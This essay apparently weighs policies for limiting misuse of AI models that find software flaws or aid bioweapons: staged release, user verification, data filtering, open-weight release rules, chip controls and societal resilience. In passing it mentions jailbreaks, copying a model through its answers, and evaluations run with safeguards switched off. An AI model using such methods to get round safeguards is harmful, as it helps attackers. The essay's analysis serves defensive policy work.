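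The best evidence for this approach comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That was over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Within about six weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software.

In April, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer (*Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*) that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in "something like six months". Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which can build complete exploits by itself, came out four months later. Anthropic had released a model of the same class as Mythos Preview to the public, with safeguards, in June, two months after announcing Mythos Preview, according to Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public*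 (2026).

Anthropic's Glasswing found many security flaws in four months, but few of them were fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. By 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard counted 37,966 possible flaws and listed 7,349 of them individually. After Garrity removed duplicates and withdrawn reports, 5,276 remained. Of those, 217 (4 percent) had been fixed, and another 4,866 were with the software's maintainers but had no recorded fix.

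The maintainers also had to deal with false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who runs the widely used data-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He had examined 34 by early November and found that 19 were not security flaws. Six were real but of low severity.

The count of 217 understates what the programme achieved. Mozilla alone made more fixes than that, and Anthropic says the count misses some patches that developers don't announce. Companies can patch their own code much faster. Customers using a Claude security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

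The head start therefore helped large companies with security staff much more than it helped volunteers. Anthropic has since tried to narrow the gap. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, published in August, announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, and in October the company launched a scanner that maintainers can use on request. Maintainers still have to do the checking themselves, though, and they lack the time for it.

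One company's restraint also does little to delay misuse if its competitors don't hold back too. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at hacking. Anthropic has a commercial interest in limited release, because it planned to charge participants for the model once their free credits ran out. But the later progress of open-weight models supports its warning.

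### Checking who the user is

Verifying users' identities lets a provider give some of them more access. Since 6 October, Anthropic has offered security professionals three levels of access to its most capable models, with fewer of the filters that block hacking requests. Without such a scheme, a provider has to choose between filters that hamper defenders and looser ones that help attackers. This is a strong argument for verification even when open copies exist, because defenders still benefit from a better model than attackers have.

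Verification does much less to stop criminals. Someone whom Anthropic turns away can download GLM-5.3, so the check denies them only what the closed model does better. False identities are also a problem, because copiers would value an account with reduced filters more than an ordinary one. Strict checks reduce that risk but may exclude the volunteer maintainers who most need help. A provider could partly address this by limiting access to a particular project, so that maintainers could test their own software but not somebody else's.

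### Leaving hazardous knowledge out of the teacher

A provider can also remove dangerous material from its public model's training data, since a jailbreak cannot extract a fact that the model never learned. This would also address the problem of harmless answers making a student model better at hazardous chemistry. The provider could keep a second model, trained on the full data, for verified biologists and chemists.

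The earlier experiments suggest that this works best for rare facts and badly for hacking. Even for rare facts, it protects only against a copier getting them from this teacher. The student's base model may already contain the knowledge, or its developer may add it. Much of the knowledge needed to make a pathogen more dangerous is also useful for developing vaccines, so removing it from the public model would slow some of the people working on defences, unless verification for the second model were quick and reliable.

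### Rules for releasing open weights

Once a laboratory has made a capable copy, only its decision not to publish keeps everyone else from getting it. Pilz and colleagues want developers to give their weights only to responsible researchers. They build on Seger and colleagues, who accepted that open release has benefits, such as independent scrutiny, but looked for safer ways to obtain them.

A rule on publication needs a way to decide which releases are too dangerous. Kapoor and Bommasani (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning the risk that an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. If 20 of 1,000 would-be attackers would succeed with existing tools and 23 with the new model, the release adds three successes. A test that counted only the 23 successes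 with the model would greatly exaggerate its effect.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of Kapoor and Bommasani's method for assessing the misuse risk that open models add. An analyst specifies the threat, examines the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how hard it would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. In 2024, Kapoor and Bommasani found that most misuse studies had not clearly measured added risk. They thought it was low for automated searches for software flaws, where both attackers and defenders already had earlier tools.

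GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox made the evidence stronger in 2026. But such experiments measure what a model can do, not how many more attacks follow. Moody's found no publicly documented campaign by real attackers on the scale of the incidents that AI companies had reported from their own tests. That may change quickly, and the lack of public evidence is weak reassurance because attackers have good reason to hide their methods.

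A model's marginal risk also depends heavily on what it is compared with. Moonshot defended the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro by pointing to stronger closed models that were already public. But those models have filters and account checks, so the fair comparison is with what a criminal can get from them despite these controls.

If the baseline moves with every release, small increases can add up to a large one without any single release looking serious. For example, ten models in a row that each add three successful attackers per thousand would raise the number from 20 to 50 per thousand. A regulator could avoid this by also limiting the total increase from a fixed starting year.

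If another laboratory would publish an equivalent model two months later, stopping the first release prevents only two months of added risk. The main practical weakness of any national rule is that laboratories in other countries can still publish such models. The strongest open-weight models come from China, so an American rule could hold back Amazon or OpenAI while the models that criminals would choose stayed available.

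In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan also object to licensing on grounds of liberty, because it would restrict developers and users who have harmed nobody in order to prevent harms that may not occur. They expect demands for control to grow with every new model. They recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation against a programmer who had released some. The courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

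The comparison is limited because encryption mainly protects its users, whereas a model that writes exploits can be used to attack other people directly. But it does show that governments can misjudge which uses of a technology will matter most. A short delay for testing would do much less harm than a permanent ban, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves think testing before release, done well, could give defenders useful time.

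### Limits on chips

Chip controls affect laboratories that train large models. In the earlier illustration, where the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3.8 each year, halving a follower's computing budget would add about six months to its lag. If the factor were ten, the cut would add less than four months. A laboratory that doubled its training efficiency by copying another model's answers would cancel the effect of the cut, so chip limits and defences against copying depend on each other.

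Toner thinks export controls on chips can realistically limit who builds the largest computing clusters, but can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement. Kapoor and Narayanan call the controls a modest intervention that reasonable people can disagree about, but estimate that publicly available models would still be at most a few months behind. A delay of a few months would help against misuse, but only temporarily. The controls may be easier to justify by their effect on competition between states than by their effect on misuse.

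### Defences outside the model

The remaining option is to make attacks less harmful whichever model the attacker uses. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, given how widely it has spread. They present it as a complement to controls on models, which they expect to become less feasible as the number of developers of advanced AI grows.

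In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defence and say it "must become central". One reason, given in Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight Institute, is that controls on access rely on a single barrier. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, that barrier fails, and a society with no other defences suffers more.

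Kapoor and Narayanan point to the history of computer security. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws on a scale that no person could match. Although anyone could download them, they became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do. But the transition to a secure internet was not painless, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk this time. They want governments to pay for testing those systems and to reward people who report flaws in them.

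The work is already straining the people who do it. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) discusses "Black October", a name for the rush of critical flaws made public that month. Lambert takes reports of overworked response teams as a sign that the system is working, but he expects the number of newly discovered flaws to take a long time to level off. Defenders may therefore fall behind even if they patch faster than ever.

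The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into a simulated network with strong security and no deliberately planted weakness in every run they completed. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, people will be able to download a model with that ability in the first half of 2027. Organisations that haven't yet taken basic measures, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, have until then to do so.

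In software, an installed patch completely stops attacks on the flaw it fixes. Biological attacks are harder to defend against. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. In such fields, a better model gives defenders little protection, so they need to stop attacks before they happen.

DNA screening tries to stop misuse at a physical step. A company that makes DNA to order compares each request with known dangerous sequences and checks the customer before filling the order. A criminal with perfect instructions would still need the DNA, and the check works the same way whether the instructions came from an open-weight model, a closed one or a textbook. When screening is voluntary, though, a buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't do it, even if most companies do. A dangerous sequence may also get through if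 it doesn't resemble any of the known ones.

Toner would combine screening with broader vaccines, stores of protective equipment and better monitoring for outbreaks. Some of these would take years, far longer than any delay that controls on models have achieved. The case for withholding dangerous capabilities is therefore stronger in biology than in hacking. Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare ways of restricting such capabilities before they appear. Kapoor and Narayanan put more weight on what an attacker must do after getting instructions, which takes equipment and practical laboratory skill. Which view is right depends on how much an AI model can help a novice with that practical work, and tests of biological knowledge don't measure this.
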